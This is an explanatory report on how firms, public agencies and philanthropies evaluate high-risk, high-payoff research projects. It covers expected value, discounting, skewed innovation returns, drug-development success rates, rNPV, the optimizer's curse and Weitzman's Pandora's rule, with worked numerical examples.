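# Research portfolios of long shots: how firms and funders decide on projects with small chances of large payoffs

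## Why a funder might choose projects that will probably fail

A long shot is a research project that will probably fail but would repay its cost many times over if it worked. Companies, government agencies and charitable foundations fund such projects, usually several at a time, expecting a few successes to cover the losses on the rest. A funder's portfolio is the set of projects it pays for. Economists, decision theorists and finance scholars have studied how a funder should choose these projects, how much to spend on each and when to stop.

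In *Funding Long Shots* (2019), the finance scholars Hull, Lo and Stein define a long shot as a project that is unlikely to succeed, needs a lot of money at the start, takes years to bring in any cash, and offers a payoff far larger than the investment. Their examples include fusion energy, quantum computing and treatments for Alzheimer's disease. A lottery ticket doesn't fit this definition, despite its tiny chance of a huge prize, because it costs little and pays within days. In a summary for the journal's *Practitioner's Digest* (2019), the three concede that words like "large" and "low" depend on context, which leaves the concept ill-defined by academic standards, though they think investors recognise a long shot well enough when asked to fund one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the term more loosely in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, applying it to Google at its founding, even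 though Google needed far less money at the start than a fusion reactor does. Google's founders were students with established competitors and no clear business model, and more than one investor turned them down.

### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The usual argument for funding a long shot is based on its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million. Project A is certain to return $12 million. Project B has a 5% chance of returning $400 million and otherwise returns nothing.

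Expected gain of A = 12 − 10 = 2

Expected gain of B = (0.05 × 400) + (0.95 × 0) − 10 = 10

By this measure B is five times as good as A, but 95 times in 100 it loses the funder's whole investment. The expected gain of 10 is an average over many imagined repetitions. A funder who tries B once ends up either 390 ahead or 10 behind.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made the same argument in an April 2016 letter to shareholders, which Retail Week printed. He argued for taking a 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff, even though the bet would fail nine times in ten. That bet has an expected return of 10 for every 1 staked. Project B's is only 2 for every 1, which leaves less room for error in estimating its chance of success. If the true chance were 2.5% instead of 5%, B would merely break even, and at 2% it would lose money on average. The funder would learn almost nothing from a single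 failure about which figure was right, since failure is likely under all of them.

A risk-neutral funder ranks gambles by expected value alone and picks B. A risk-averse funder prefers a surer outcome to a gamble of equal expected value, and may give up some expected value to get it. How much it gives up depends partly on how large the stake is relative to the funder's wealth. Suppose a funder cares about the logarithm of its total wealth, so that it values every doubling equally. With 100 in the bank, it would regard B as equivalent to a sure loss of about 2, and would rather do nothing. The same funder with 1,000 in the bank would regard B as equivalent to a sure gain of about 7, and would choose it over A.

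Both calculations ignore how long the payoff takes to arrive. Present value is what a future sum is worth today. A payoff of X that arrives in t years, discounted at a yearly rate r, has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t. At 10% a year, 400 in ten years' time is worth about 154 now. B's expected return then falls from 20 to 7.7, which is less than the project costs. At that rate, B is worth its cost only if the money arrives within about seven years. Long shots usually take a long time to pay off, so a funder needs to estimate when the payoff would arrive as well as how large it would be.

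The funder benefits from option value, which is the extra worth of being able, but not obliged, to act later when more is known. Suppose that B's cost of 10 includes 1 for an initial trial, which has a 50% chance of showing that the project cannot work. If it does, the funder stops and keeps the remaining 9. The expected return is still 20, but the expected cost falls from 10 to 1 + (0.5 × 9) = 5.5, so the expected gain rises from 10 to 14.5. The option to stop is therefore worth 4.5, almost half the original expected gain.

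### How skewed the returns are

Project B is hypothetical. The best-known evidence that real innovation pays in a similar way comes from Scherer and Harhoff (2000). *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* brought together eight sets of data on what inventions and young technology companies had earned. In every set, returns were skewed toward a few cases, with the top 10% earning between 48% and 93% of the total.

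A companion paper, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, gives the details of each set.

| Data set | What the researchers measured | Cases | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | Value of German inventions with patents applied for in 1977 and kept in force until 1995 | 772 | 88% |
| US patents | The same, for inventions of US origin with German patents | 222 | 81–85% |
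| Harvard University | Royalties on licensed bundles of patents, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% |
| Six US research universities | Royalties on licensed bundles of patents, for each year from 1991 to 1994 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% |
| Venture Economics | Gains and losses on venture capital investments in startups, 1969–1988 | 383 | 62% |
| Horsley Keogh | The same, from another compiler | 670 | 59% |
| Stock market listings | Value in 1995 of equal stakes in high-technology companies that listed in 1983–1986 | 110 | 62% |
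| New drugs | Present value of profits on drugs launched in the US in the 1970s and in 1980–1984 | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |

Patents have the most concentrated returns and drugs the least, but part of the difference may come from how the drug returns were calculated. The drug figures apply one profit margin to every product's sales, so if the best-selling drugs also had the highest margins, their true share of returns was higher than the figures show.

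A high failure rate alone does not produce numbers like these. Scherer and colleagues used research by the economist Edwin Mansfield on projects in 16 chemical, drug, electronics and petroleum companies. On average, 57% of the projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an acceptable return, for an overall success rate of 27%. When they simulated firms whose three success rates varied around these averages but whose potential profits were all the same size, the top 10% took only 23.8% of the total. To get near the real figures, they had to let the potential profits vary greatly too. Luck can also account for much of the concentration. In another simulation, they gave 100 imaginary companies the same average growth rate and varied each one's growth at random every month. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the value, though none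 had started with an advantage.

Skewed returns also don't guarantee good returns. Scherer and colleagues tracked a notional 1,000 dollars invested in each of 110 companies that had listed on the stock market. By the end of 1995 the 110,000 dollars had grown to 534,580. The same money in the NASDAQ index would have reached 501,908, a difference they call statistically insignificant. Three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) supplied 207,675 dollars of the total, and without them the portfolio would have trailed the index badly. The first search for companies had missed Microsoft, which belonged in the sample and would have turned 1,000 dollars into 129,958. Including it raises the portfolio's lead over the index from 6.5% to about 31%, so omitting one company out of 111 changes the conclusion about the whole strategy.

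Scherer and Harhoff argued that a technology programme should not be marked down for having many economic failures, and that evaluators should look mainly at its few big successes. People who run a programme often need a sizeable array of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success, although much of the variability in results remains even with a large number. Edison and Carman make a related point about support programmes for small businesses, where a small fraction of very good outcomes can affect an evaluator's conclusions. This advice is sound, but it gives an evaluator little help with a programme that has had no big success yet. Twenty independent projects like B would all fail about 36% of the time, and an evaluator would then find it hard to tell them from twenty bad ideas.

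### The failures that nobody recorded

Most of these data sets leave out many failures. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked patent holders what their patents were worth, but only for patents renewed to full term. The university figures cover only licensed patents, and the drug figures cover only drugs that reached the market. Research that led nowhere, or that nobody patented, is absent. A funder therefore cannot use the table to estimate how likely a new project is to succeed, or what the average project earns after its costs.

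Including the failures would normally make the returns more skewed. If companies had abandoned nine candidates for each of the 66 drugs launched in the early 1980s (an invented ratio), those 66 would be the top 10% of all attempts and account for all of the revenue. But broader samples may not look more skewed, because studies use different methods. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports estimates that the top 10% of patents from the 1950s to the 1970s held about 47% of the value in Germany, 56% in the UK and 69% in France. The bottom half held between 2% and 7%.

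Missing failures distort estimates of the average return far more, and that average is the number a risk-neutral funder most wants. Researchers see what a stake in a startup is worth only when the company lists on a stock market, finds a buyer or raises new money, all of which are more likely when the company has done well. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) corrected for the unseen cases, which reduced the average return in its data from 698% to 59%. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology-based economic development, the most probable return in the uncorrected figures was about 25%, and only 15% of the deals lost money. Returns were still skewed after the correction, as the literature review in *Beyond Picking Winners* (2026) notes.

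Newer data have the same gap. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied 26,522 startups and again found that a few did extremely well while most clustered around or below their starting level. They warn that publicly announced funding rounds under-represent failures. They also compared each investor's portfolio with random picks from the same year, industry and region, and found that the investors were no more likely to get very high results than the random picks were. Their measure is crude. It compares the money a startup raised in one round with the money it raised in the next, and gives a zero to any company that raised nothing further within three years, even one that had become profitable and did not need to. The result is therefore better evidence about which startups keep raising money than about which ones earn it. Still,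 a funder who justifies a portfolio of long shots by claiming a talent for spotting winners should expect to have to prove that talent.

### Who is deciding, and what counts as a payoff

The 400 in project B has so far been a bare number. What belongs in it depends on who is paying.

A firm spends its shareholders' money, and its payoff is the profit it can keep. Amazon's *2014 Annual Report* describes its marketplace for outside sellers, Prime membership and cloud computing business as bold bets that sensible people had doubted, and anticipates financial returns from them for many years. A firm has no financial reason to count spillovers, which are benefits to others who did not pay for the research. It may even count them as a loss where they help a competitor.

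A public agency spends taxpayers' money, so it has reason to count spillovers, the benefits its projects bring to others, in full. The US National Academies give the standard argument for public support of companies' research, which is that the long-run gains to consumers, other firms and the national economy should exceed the funded company's own returns. Under the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, the agency must consider economic growth, scientific innovation and quality of life in the United Kingdom, and may give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. The total benefit doesn't show who gains, however. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites evidence that firms and their workers often share the profits from patents unevenly.

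This difference can reverse a decision even when the firm and the agency agree about the science and the odds. Suppose the firm could keep 150 of B's 400 and the other 250 would go to customers and imitators. The firm's expected return is 0.05 × 150 = 7.5, so it should refuse to spend 10. The agency counts the full 400, so its expected return is still 20 and it should go ahead.

A philanthropic funder can count benefits to anyone in any country, so it needs a way to compare different kinds of benefit. GiveWell (2025), which recommends and funds charitable programmes, assigns "moral weights" to outcomes such as preventing a death or doubling a household's income. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that has defended philanthropic long shots as "hits-based giving", converts health and income gains into a common unit. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it described this unit as the welfare gained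 when someone with an income of 50,000 dollars a year receives one more dollar. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody, so an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with 500 dollars a year as to someone with 50,000.

If B's 400 reached people that poor, in small amounts each, it would count as 40,000. A 5% chance of it would be worth 2,000, or 200 for every dollar spent. B still might not win the grant, because a philanthropic funder also has its own project A, a well-tested programme that would almost certainly help the same people.

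## Estimating the chance of success and the size of the payoff

Project B's 5% chance of success and payoff of 400 were given. A funder considering a real proposal has to estimate both numbers, often with help from the people asking for the money. One useful calculation doesn't require an estimate of the chance of success.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a project costs K today and, if it succeeds, pays X after t years. At a yearly discount rate r, success has a present value of V = X / (1 + r)^t. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain is p × V − K, which equals zero when

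p = K / V

This value of p is the break-even probability. A risk-neutral funder should go ahead if it thinks the project's real chance is higher.

If a project costs 20 and its payoff of 1,000 would come at once, the break-even probability is 20 / 1,000 = 2%. If the payoff would come in ten years and the discount rate is 10%, it is worth 386 today and the break-even probability rises to 20 / 386 = 5.2%. With a fifteen-year wait, the break-even probability is 8.4%. A funder who forgets to discount could therefore accept a project whose chance of success is less than half the break-even probability.

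The result is only as accurate as the payoff estimate, and successes vary widely in size. The formula uses the average payoff of a success, even though most successes will pay far less. Suppose that nine successes in ten would pay 100 and the tenth would pay 9,100. The average is then 1,000, and if the payoff came immediately, the project would need a 2% chance of success. A cautious analyst who used the typical payoff of 100 would conclude that it needs a 20% chance.

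### Technical and commercial success

A project can meet its technical goals and still lose money. In the companies that Edwin Mansfield studied, fewer than half of the projects that met their technical goals went on to earn an acceptable return. Expected commercial value, or ECV, treats the two hurdles separately:

ECV = (PV × Pcs − C) × Pts − D

- PV is the present value of the product's future earnings if it succeeds in the market.
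- Pcs is the probability of commercial success, given that the technology works.
- C is the cost of commercialisation, meaning the launch and whatever the firm must build for it.
- Pts is the probability of technical success.
- D is the cost of development.

The part in brackets is what the project is worth once the technology works. The firm pays D for a probability Pts that the technology will work, and pays C only if it does.

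The same calculation works with more stages. Cooper (2013), in *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?*, gives a four-stage example in which a successful product would earn a present value of $50 million. The calculation works backwards from launch, when the project is worth 50 × 0.7 − 3 = $32 million. At the start of development it is worth 32 × 0.7 − 3 = $19.4 million, and the earlier stages in the table are calculated the same way.

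| Stage | Cost ($ million) | Chance of passing | Value at the start of the stage ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | 0.3 | 50% | 5.2 |
| Detailed investigation | 0.7 | 60% | 10.9 |
| Development | 3 | 70% | 19.4 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 70% | 32 |

The chance of passing all four stages is 14.7%. Cooper compares the ECV of $5.2 million with a simpler calculation that multiplies the payoff by 14.7% and subtracts the whole $7 million cost, which leaves $350,000. Expected earnings are $7.35 million in both, but the ECV subtracts only about $2.2 million in expected costs, because most failures happen before the expensive stages. Cooper calls ECV the more correct approach, which is true if managers stop a project that fails a stage. If they tend to carry on regardless, the lower figure is closer.

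Multiplying several chances multiplies their errors. If the project's champions had overstated each of the four chances by a fifth, so that the first was really about 42% and the others proportionally lower, the overall chance would be 7% and the ECV would fall to about $2 million. In a 2023 article in the *IEEE Engineering Management Review*, Cooper suggests two ways to get better estimates. One is a modified Delphi process, a structured way of pooling a group's predictions. The other is a set of tables, based on past projects, that convert a project's main characteristics into odds.

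### Success rates in drug development

Drug development has the best records of how often projects succeed, because companies must test drugs in a fixed sequence and usually register their trials. They mainly test whether a drug is safe in Phase I, look for signs that it works in Phase II, and test it on many more patients in Phase III. A regulator then reviews the results.

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) uses Biomedtracker, a commercial database, to calculate the share of programmes that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) lists the stage rates from earlier studies, two of which are comparable.

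| Period | Sample | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Regulator's review | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 4,451 compounds | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 2011–2020 | 9,704 programmes | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 10,954 programmes | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Most of the decline is in Phase I, which over 75% of programmes passed in 2006–2008 and fewer than 40% in 2021–2023. Chancellor attributes this to companies testing earlier whether a drug works, so that they drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. A falling Phase I rate can therefore be a sign of better management. Phase III rates also fell, which is harder to excuse because failures there cost the most.

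Schuhmacher and colleagues object to multiplying stage rates together because this can miss trials that combine two phases or skip one. They instead divided the 274 first approvals that 18 large companies won between 2006 and 2022 by the 2,092 active ingredients those companies tested in that period, which gives a success rate of 13.1%. The average of the companies' own rates was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. This method is also imperfect, because some of the approved drugs had entered trials before 2006 and some of the unapproved ones were still in trials in 2022.

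The estimates of 6.7% and 14.3% differ partly because the researchers counted different things. If a drug fails against three diseases and wins approval for a fourth, Chancellor counts one success in four programmes, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success in one. Schuhmacher's study also covers only large, experienced companies. Chancellor's 6.7% is therefore the better starting point for a funder considering one drug for one disease.

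It should then adjust for the disease. Chancellor's overall rates run from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disorders, with cancer at 4.7%. Narrower groups differ even more. In *Clinical Success Is No Longer One Number*, Dimakakos, Smietana and colleagues report that about 40% of breast cancer programmes that reach Phase III win approval, compared with 67% for the HER2-low subtype and 12% for the triple-negative subtype. They work for a company that sells such analysis and don't say how many programmes each subtype includes, so their claim that the difference isn't noise is hard to judge. But someone buying a triple-negative drug based on the 40% average could be overpaying by a factor of three.

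More recent figures are less complete. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before. In small biotechnology companies, however, 75% of programmes that used AI passed Phase I over the latest three years, a far higher share than among comparable programmes without it. The AI group was small, its Phase II success rate was about the same as that of the other programmes, and too few of its programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. If 75% of all programmes passed Phase I and Chancellor's other rates stayed the same, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%.

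All these rates measure only technical success, which here means approval. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011, and found that 49% appeared on a list of the top 3,000 drugs. Sales are a poor measure for a drug that treats a rare disease, so some of the other drugs may have done what their makers hoped. Still, using 49% as a rough value for Pcs would cut the 6.7% to about 3.3%. Approval rates are also a poor guide to the size of the payoff. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, but its arthritis drug Humira had sales of nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023.

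### Risk-adjusted present value

Drug companies put these rates into a calculation called risk-adjusted net present value, or rNPV, which *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*, a review of published success rates, describes as the industry standard. It works like ECV but keeps track of when each sum changes hands:

rNPV = the sum, over all years t, of Pt × CFt / (1 + r)^t

CFt is the cash the project would bring in or use up in year t, Pt is the probability that the project survives to year t, and r is the discount rate.

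This example uses Chancellor's success rates, a 10% discount rate, and invented costs and earnings in millions of dollars. The 2,000 is the value at launch of all later profits.

| Event | Year | Chance of getting there | Cash flow | Risk-adjusted present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I starts | 0 | 100% | −10 | −10.0 |
| Phase II starts | 2 | 47.3% | −30 | −11.7 |
| Phase III starts | 4 | 13.2% | −150 | −13.6 |
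| Launch | 8 | 6.7% | +2,000 | +62.4 |
| Total | | | | +27.1 |

Phase III costs five times as much as Phase II but adds only slightly more to the expected cost, because few drugs reach Phase III. The project would break even if the drug were worth about 1,130 at launch.

Raising the discount rate because the project might fail is a common mistake. The probabilities already account for that risk, so a higher rate counts it twice. At 25% a year, the same project would be worth −4.8 and the company would turn it down. A somewhat higher rate can be justified for other reasons, for example if the drug's sales would rise and fall with the wider economy.

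Cost estimates also need care. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million to develop a new drug, with a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion, and a figure about 77% lower for drugs that treat rare diseases. Schuhmacher and colleagues put large companies' research spending at $6.1 billion per new drug, which already includes the money spent on failures. A company that used this figure as the cost of one project, and then multiplied the payoff by the chance of success, would count the failures twice.

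### Fields without a record

Outside drug development, records of how often projects succeed are much thinner. *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023) cites a success rate of about 60% for new products that a firm has approved for launch, and closer to 25% for products entering development. These are rough averages for ordinary products, so they can't be used to estimate a fusion reactor's chance of success. Drug researchers, by comparison, have records covering six decades. *Need for NAMs* collected 60 overlapping estimates of how often drugs fail in trials, the earliest for drugs that entered trials in 1963.

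When a field has had no successes yet, a short run of failures is only weak evidence that the chance of success is close to zero. If 20 independent projects have all failed, the chance of success for each could still be as high as 14%, since at that chance 20 straight failures would happen about one time in 20. For the project that needed a 5.2% chance to break even, it would take 57 straight failures in its group to rule out that chance by the same standard, and few fields of expensive research have made that many comparable attempts.

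A funder with no success rate for its own field has to use the rate from the most similar field that has one, then adjust it by judgement. Two reasonable people could easily make estimates that differ by a factor of five.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors of that size blur the ranking of projects and also tend to inflate the estimate for the one chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. A project can rank first because it is good or because its value was greatly overestimated, so picking the top project selects for overestimates as well as for quality.

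If 100 proposals are all worth nothing, and an analyst's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate will be about 50 on average. With ten proposals, it will be about 31. A funder that considers more proposals will therefore tend to see a higher top estimate, even when none of the proposals has any value.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what the funder knew about such projects beforehand. Suppose that true net values average m, with standard deviation s, and that estimates have errors with standard deviation e. If both follow the normal bell curve, the best guess at a project's true value is

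m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

If true net values average 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and estimation errors have a standard deviation of 20, then true values account for 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2 of the variance in estimates. A project with an estimate of +50 is therefore worth +10 on average, and about 13% of such projects have a negative net value.

This correction can change the ranking only when some estimates are noisier than others, because equally noisy estimates all shrink by the same proportion. A second project, in a field that the analyst knows well, might have an estimate of only +20 with an error of 5. Its fraction is 100 / 125 = 0.8, so its adjusted value is +16, and it moves ahead of the project at +50. Long shots usually have noisier estimates than safer projects, so the correction usually lowers their values more.

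Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their paper because a simulation error had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment in some cases. The qualitative results still held, including the finding that disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart.

The bell curve is a bigger worry here, because research returns are so skewed. Suppose 99 projects in 100 are truly worth −1 and the other is worth +100. The average is still about 0 and the standard deviation about 10. With the same noisy analyst, a project with an estimate of +50 is worth only 0.1 on average, because it is almost certainly one of the −1 projects with a lucky estimate. But a project with an estimate of +90 is worth 99.6 on average, where the formula above would have given 18. A funder that believes in rare, enormous successes should ignore most good-looking estimates and take the few extraordinary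 ones very seriously. It must also be sure of the size of its errors, because if they were a little larger than it thought, the estimate of +90 would be much weaker evidence.

Ideally, the funder estimates m, s and e by comparing its own past estimates with results. Such comparisons can also reveal plain optimism, a separate problem that the formula doesn't fix. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* found that 25 of 50 clinical trials produced a positive result, including 10 of the 15 industry trials and 15 of the 35 that researchers had initiated. Planners commonly make a trial large enough to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, assuming the effect is real. Anyone who uses that figure as the trial's chance of success will be too hopeful, even if the planners were honest about their doubts.

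Published averages can mislead in a similar way. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average success rate of 42% for diseases with at least 25 positive trials and 53% for the ten diseases with the most. Because Citeline chose these diseases by their number of positive trials, both figures are probably too high to use as base rates for a new trial.

### Whether anyone can estimate such small chances

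One could object that these estimates are falsely precise, because nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance, even in hindsight. Twenty failures in a row are less than twice as likely at a 2% chance of success as at 5%, so even that record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Yet if a project needs a 5.2% chance of success to be worth funding, a difference of that size can determine whether to fund it.

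Cooper writes that project teams at the manufacturer ITT Industries used to bring full present-value calculations to their first reviews. The analysis was far more sophisticated than the data, which were largely speculative and often wrong, and the more innovative projects suffered because managers had no confidence in the figures. ITT switched to qualitative criteria for its first few reviews. Cooper recommends using scorecards at that stage, on which managers rate a project on criteria such as strategic fit and technical feasibility. Scorecards rank projects but don't show whether even the best one is worth its cost. The evidence for them is that managers rated them as more effective and efficient than financial tools, which is weaker than evidence that they pick better projects. *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* reports that member firms of an industry research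 association gave themselves 4 out of 10 for choosing the right projects.

It is better for a funder to estimate a project's chance of success, even though a single figure like 3.7% does deserve little trust, because the funder has to say yes or no either way. Saying yes to a project that costs 20 and has a present value of 386 if it works amounts to betting that its chance is above 5.2%, and an estimate lets the funder make that bet knowingly.

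A range is often enough to decide whether to fund a project. Suppose the funder can say only that the chance of success is between 1% and 10%. If the project cost 5 instead of 20, the break-even probability would be 1.3%, and nearly the whole range would be above it. If it cost 50, the break-even probability would be 13%, and the funder could refuse without further study. At a cost of 20, the break-even probability falls within the range. A risk-neutral funder who thought 1% and 10% equally likely should then act as if the chance were 5.5%, which is just enough to justify funding the project. Almost all of that average comes from the 10%, so the funder should spend its remaining time finding out whether anyone has a good reason to believe a number that high.

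Reference classes, meaning groups of similar past projects, help where they exist, and some evidence suggests that analysts can improve on the group average. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a machine-learning model that predicts drug approvals with an area under the curve of 0.78 to 0.81. Given one drug that won approval and one that didn't, the model ranks them correctly about four times in five, compared with half the time by chance. However, the model relies partly on the results of earlier trials, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that drugs given a 5% chance succeed 5% of the time. A field like fusion would have no data to train such a model on.

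A funder in any field can split a project's small chance of success into the larger chances of its individual steps, and write those down. Four steps with a 50% chance each make an overall chance of about 6%, and people have far more experience of judging even odds than of judging 6%. The errors still multiply, as they did in Cooper's example, but the first step may produce a result within a year or two. If a funder has recorded a 50% chance for the first step of 40 projects and only ten pass, it has good reason to think its estimates are too high. It may learn this a decade before any of the projects could have paid off.

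## Choosing which project to try first, and when to try several at once

A funder often has several uncertain ways to reach the same goal and will use only the best of them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows that the project with the highest expected value is sometimes the wrong one to try first.

### Alpha and omega

In Weitzman's example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop either or both of two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

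| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 (50%) or 55 (50%) | 240 (20%) or 0 (80%) |
| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha is cheaper and quicker, saves more on average, and varies less. If the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

Suppose it starts with alpha. If alpha saves 100, the department should stop, because going on to omega would be worth only 85.8 after its cost and delay. If alpha saves 55, developing omega as well is worth 56.0, slightly more than stopping. The whole plan is worth

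−15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0) / 1.1 = 55.9

If the department starts with omega instead, it stops if omega works and otherwise develops alpha, which is then worth 55.5:

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5) / 1.1² = 56.3

Starting with omega is better by 0.4. The reason is easier to see without discounting. A department that started with alpha would always go on to omega, even if alpha produced a saving of 100, and would spend 35. One that started with omega would end up with the same technology, but one time in five it would avoid paying 15 for alpha. That saves 3 on average, so starting with omega is worth 78 and starting with alpha is worth 75. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, also gives the figure of 78.

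### Reservation prices

Comparing every order by hand soon becomes impractical, since ten projects can go in more than 3.6 million orders. Weitzman avoided this by giving each project a reservation price that depends on that project alone. Imagine that the funder holds a sure reward of z. It can take z now, or try the project first and keep z as a fallback. The reservation price is the z that makes these two choices equally good:

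z = −c + β × E[max(x, z)]

Here c is the project's cost, x is its uncertain reward, E means the average over all possible rewards, and β is the discount factor, 1 / (1 + r)^t. The same equation can be written as

c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

The left side is the cost of trying the project. The right side is the expected improvement on z, minus what the funder loses by waiting for z.

For alpha, the reservation price lies between 55 and 100, so only the better outcome improves on it:

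z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × z) / 1.1, which gives z = 55.8

For omega:

z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × z) / 1.21, which gives z = 58.0

The funder should next try the untried project with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward it has found exceeds the reservation price of every untried project. Weitzman called this Pandora's rule because he described the projects as closed boxes. He proved that no other strategy has a higher expected value under his assumptions.

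In his example, the two reservation prices would be equal if omega's chance of success were 19.5% instead of 20%, and below that the department should start with alpha. But choosing the wrong order would cost the department only 0.4, so it shouldn't spend much on refining its estimate of omega's chances.

### When long shots go first

The equation becomes simpler if a project either pays R, with probability p, or pays nothing, and the funder doesn't discount:

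z = −c + p × R + (1 − p) × z

Subtracting (1 − p) × z from both sides and dividing by p gives

z = R − c / p

If the funder had an endless supply of identical projects, each costing c and succeeding with probability p, it would need 1 / p tries on average to get a success. The reservation price is the payoff from that success minus the average total cost of the tries, c / p.

The formula can also be written as (p × R − c) / p, which is the expected gain divided by the chance of success. So if two projects have the same expected gain, the one less likely to succeed should go first.

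Suppose that projects A and B from the start of this report, which cost 10 each, were rival routes to one goal. A is sure to return 12, so its reservation price is 12 − 10 = 2. B has a 5% chance of returning 400, so its reservation price is 400 − 10 / 0.05 = 200. Trying B first, and A only if B fails, has an expected gain of 11.9. Trying A first has an expected gain of only 11.4, because the funder then always pays for both.

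Only the upper end of a project's possible rewards affects its place in the order. The funder can try a project at any time, so the reason to try it now is that it might produce a result good enough to end the search. How bad its other results might be doesn't affect that reason. If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, its expected value on its own would fall from 55.5 to 30.5, but its reservation price would still be 55.8. Poor outcomes still affect the value of the whole search.

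Long shots lose this advantage when every successful project would pay the same amount, R, for example when several methods might produce the same chemical. The project with the highest chance of success per dollar then has the highest reservation price, so an expensive long shot goes last. Anyone who cites Weitzman to argue for trying a long shot first therefore needs to show that it would pay more than the alternatives if it worked, or that it is cheap to try.

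### Where the rule stops working

Pandora's rule assumes that the funder knows the probabilities and cares only about expected value. It also assumes that the projects are independent, so one result reveals nothing about the others, and that the funder uses only one of them and earns nothing until the search ends. The funder is also assumed to be unable to run two projects at once or abandon one partway. Weitzman acknowledged many of these assumptions are unrealistic, but hoped the rule would still be a rough guide to ranking projects.

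Relaxing these assumptions can change the order. A funder that can afford only one of the two technologies should develop alpha. If the projects are related, it may be better to start with the one whose result reveals most about the others. A cheap, safe project may be worth doing first if it would bring in modest benefits while the search continues. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of the problem in which the funder can adopt a technology without testing it. The best plan is then computationally hard to find in general, but a simpler plan that fixes in advance which technologies to test can always achieve at least 80% of the best plan's value.

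Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, drop the assumption that the decision maker knows the probabilities. Their decision maker chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gap between what it gets and what it would have got if it had known every result in advance. When the options look alike, it picks the next one at random, since any fixed order might leave the good one until last.

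The decision maker may also refuse to search. Suppose a success pays 30 and each try costs 1. If the results are independent, the paper's formula gives a 97% chance that the decision maker starts searching when one project is available, 78% when there are 100 and 19% when there are 200. If the results could be related in any way, the worst case is that only one project would succeed. With 59 projects, finding it would take 30 tries on average and cost as much as the success pays, so the decision maker refuses to start.

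Auster and Che's main examples are shoppers choosing among many products, and their worst-case assumption is harsh for research. A funder with even weak evidence about which approach is more promising should usually use it. Their analysis suggests that recommendations or differences in cost encourage searching by giving the decision maker a reason to start with a particular option.

In *Sequential Search with Planning*, Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study stages that come in a fixed order, where a firm pays in advance for access to later ones. In their oil exploration example, each stage costs 10 to explore and has a 50% chance of yielding 100. The reservation price is 100 − 10 / 0.5 = 80 for a firm that has already paid for access to the last stage, and 100 − 20 / 0.5 = 60 for a firm that must first pay another 10 for access. If both firms already had a result worth 70, the first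 should continue and the second should stop.

A single reservation price per stage is no longer enough, because past spending changes the cost of the next step. In this example, the firm still does best to pay for access to one stage at the start and buy more only after failures, even though it will explore 1.75 stages on average.

### Starting rival projects together

If Weitzman's department could develop alpha and omega at the same time, the plan would be worth 55.9, almost the same as starting with alpha. The department would pay for both technologies but have both results after two periods instead of three. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay and on how much the extra project adds.

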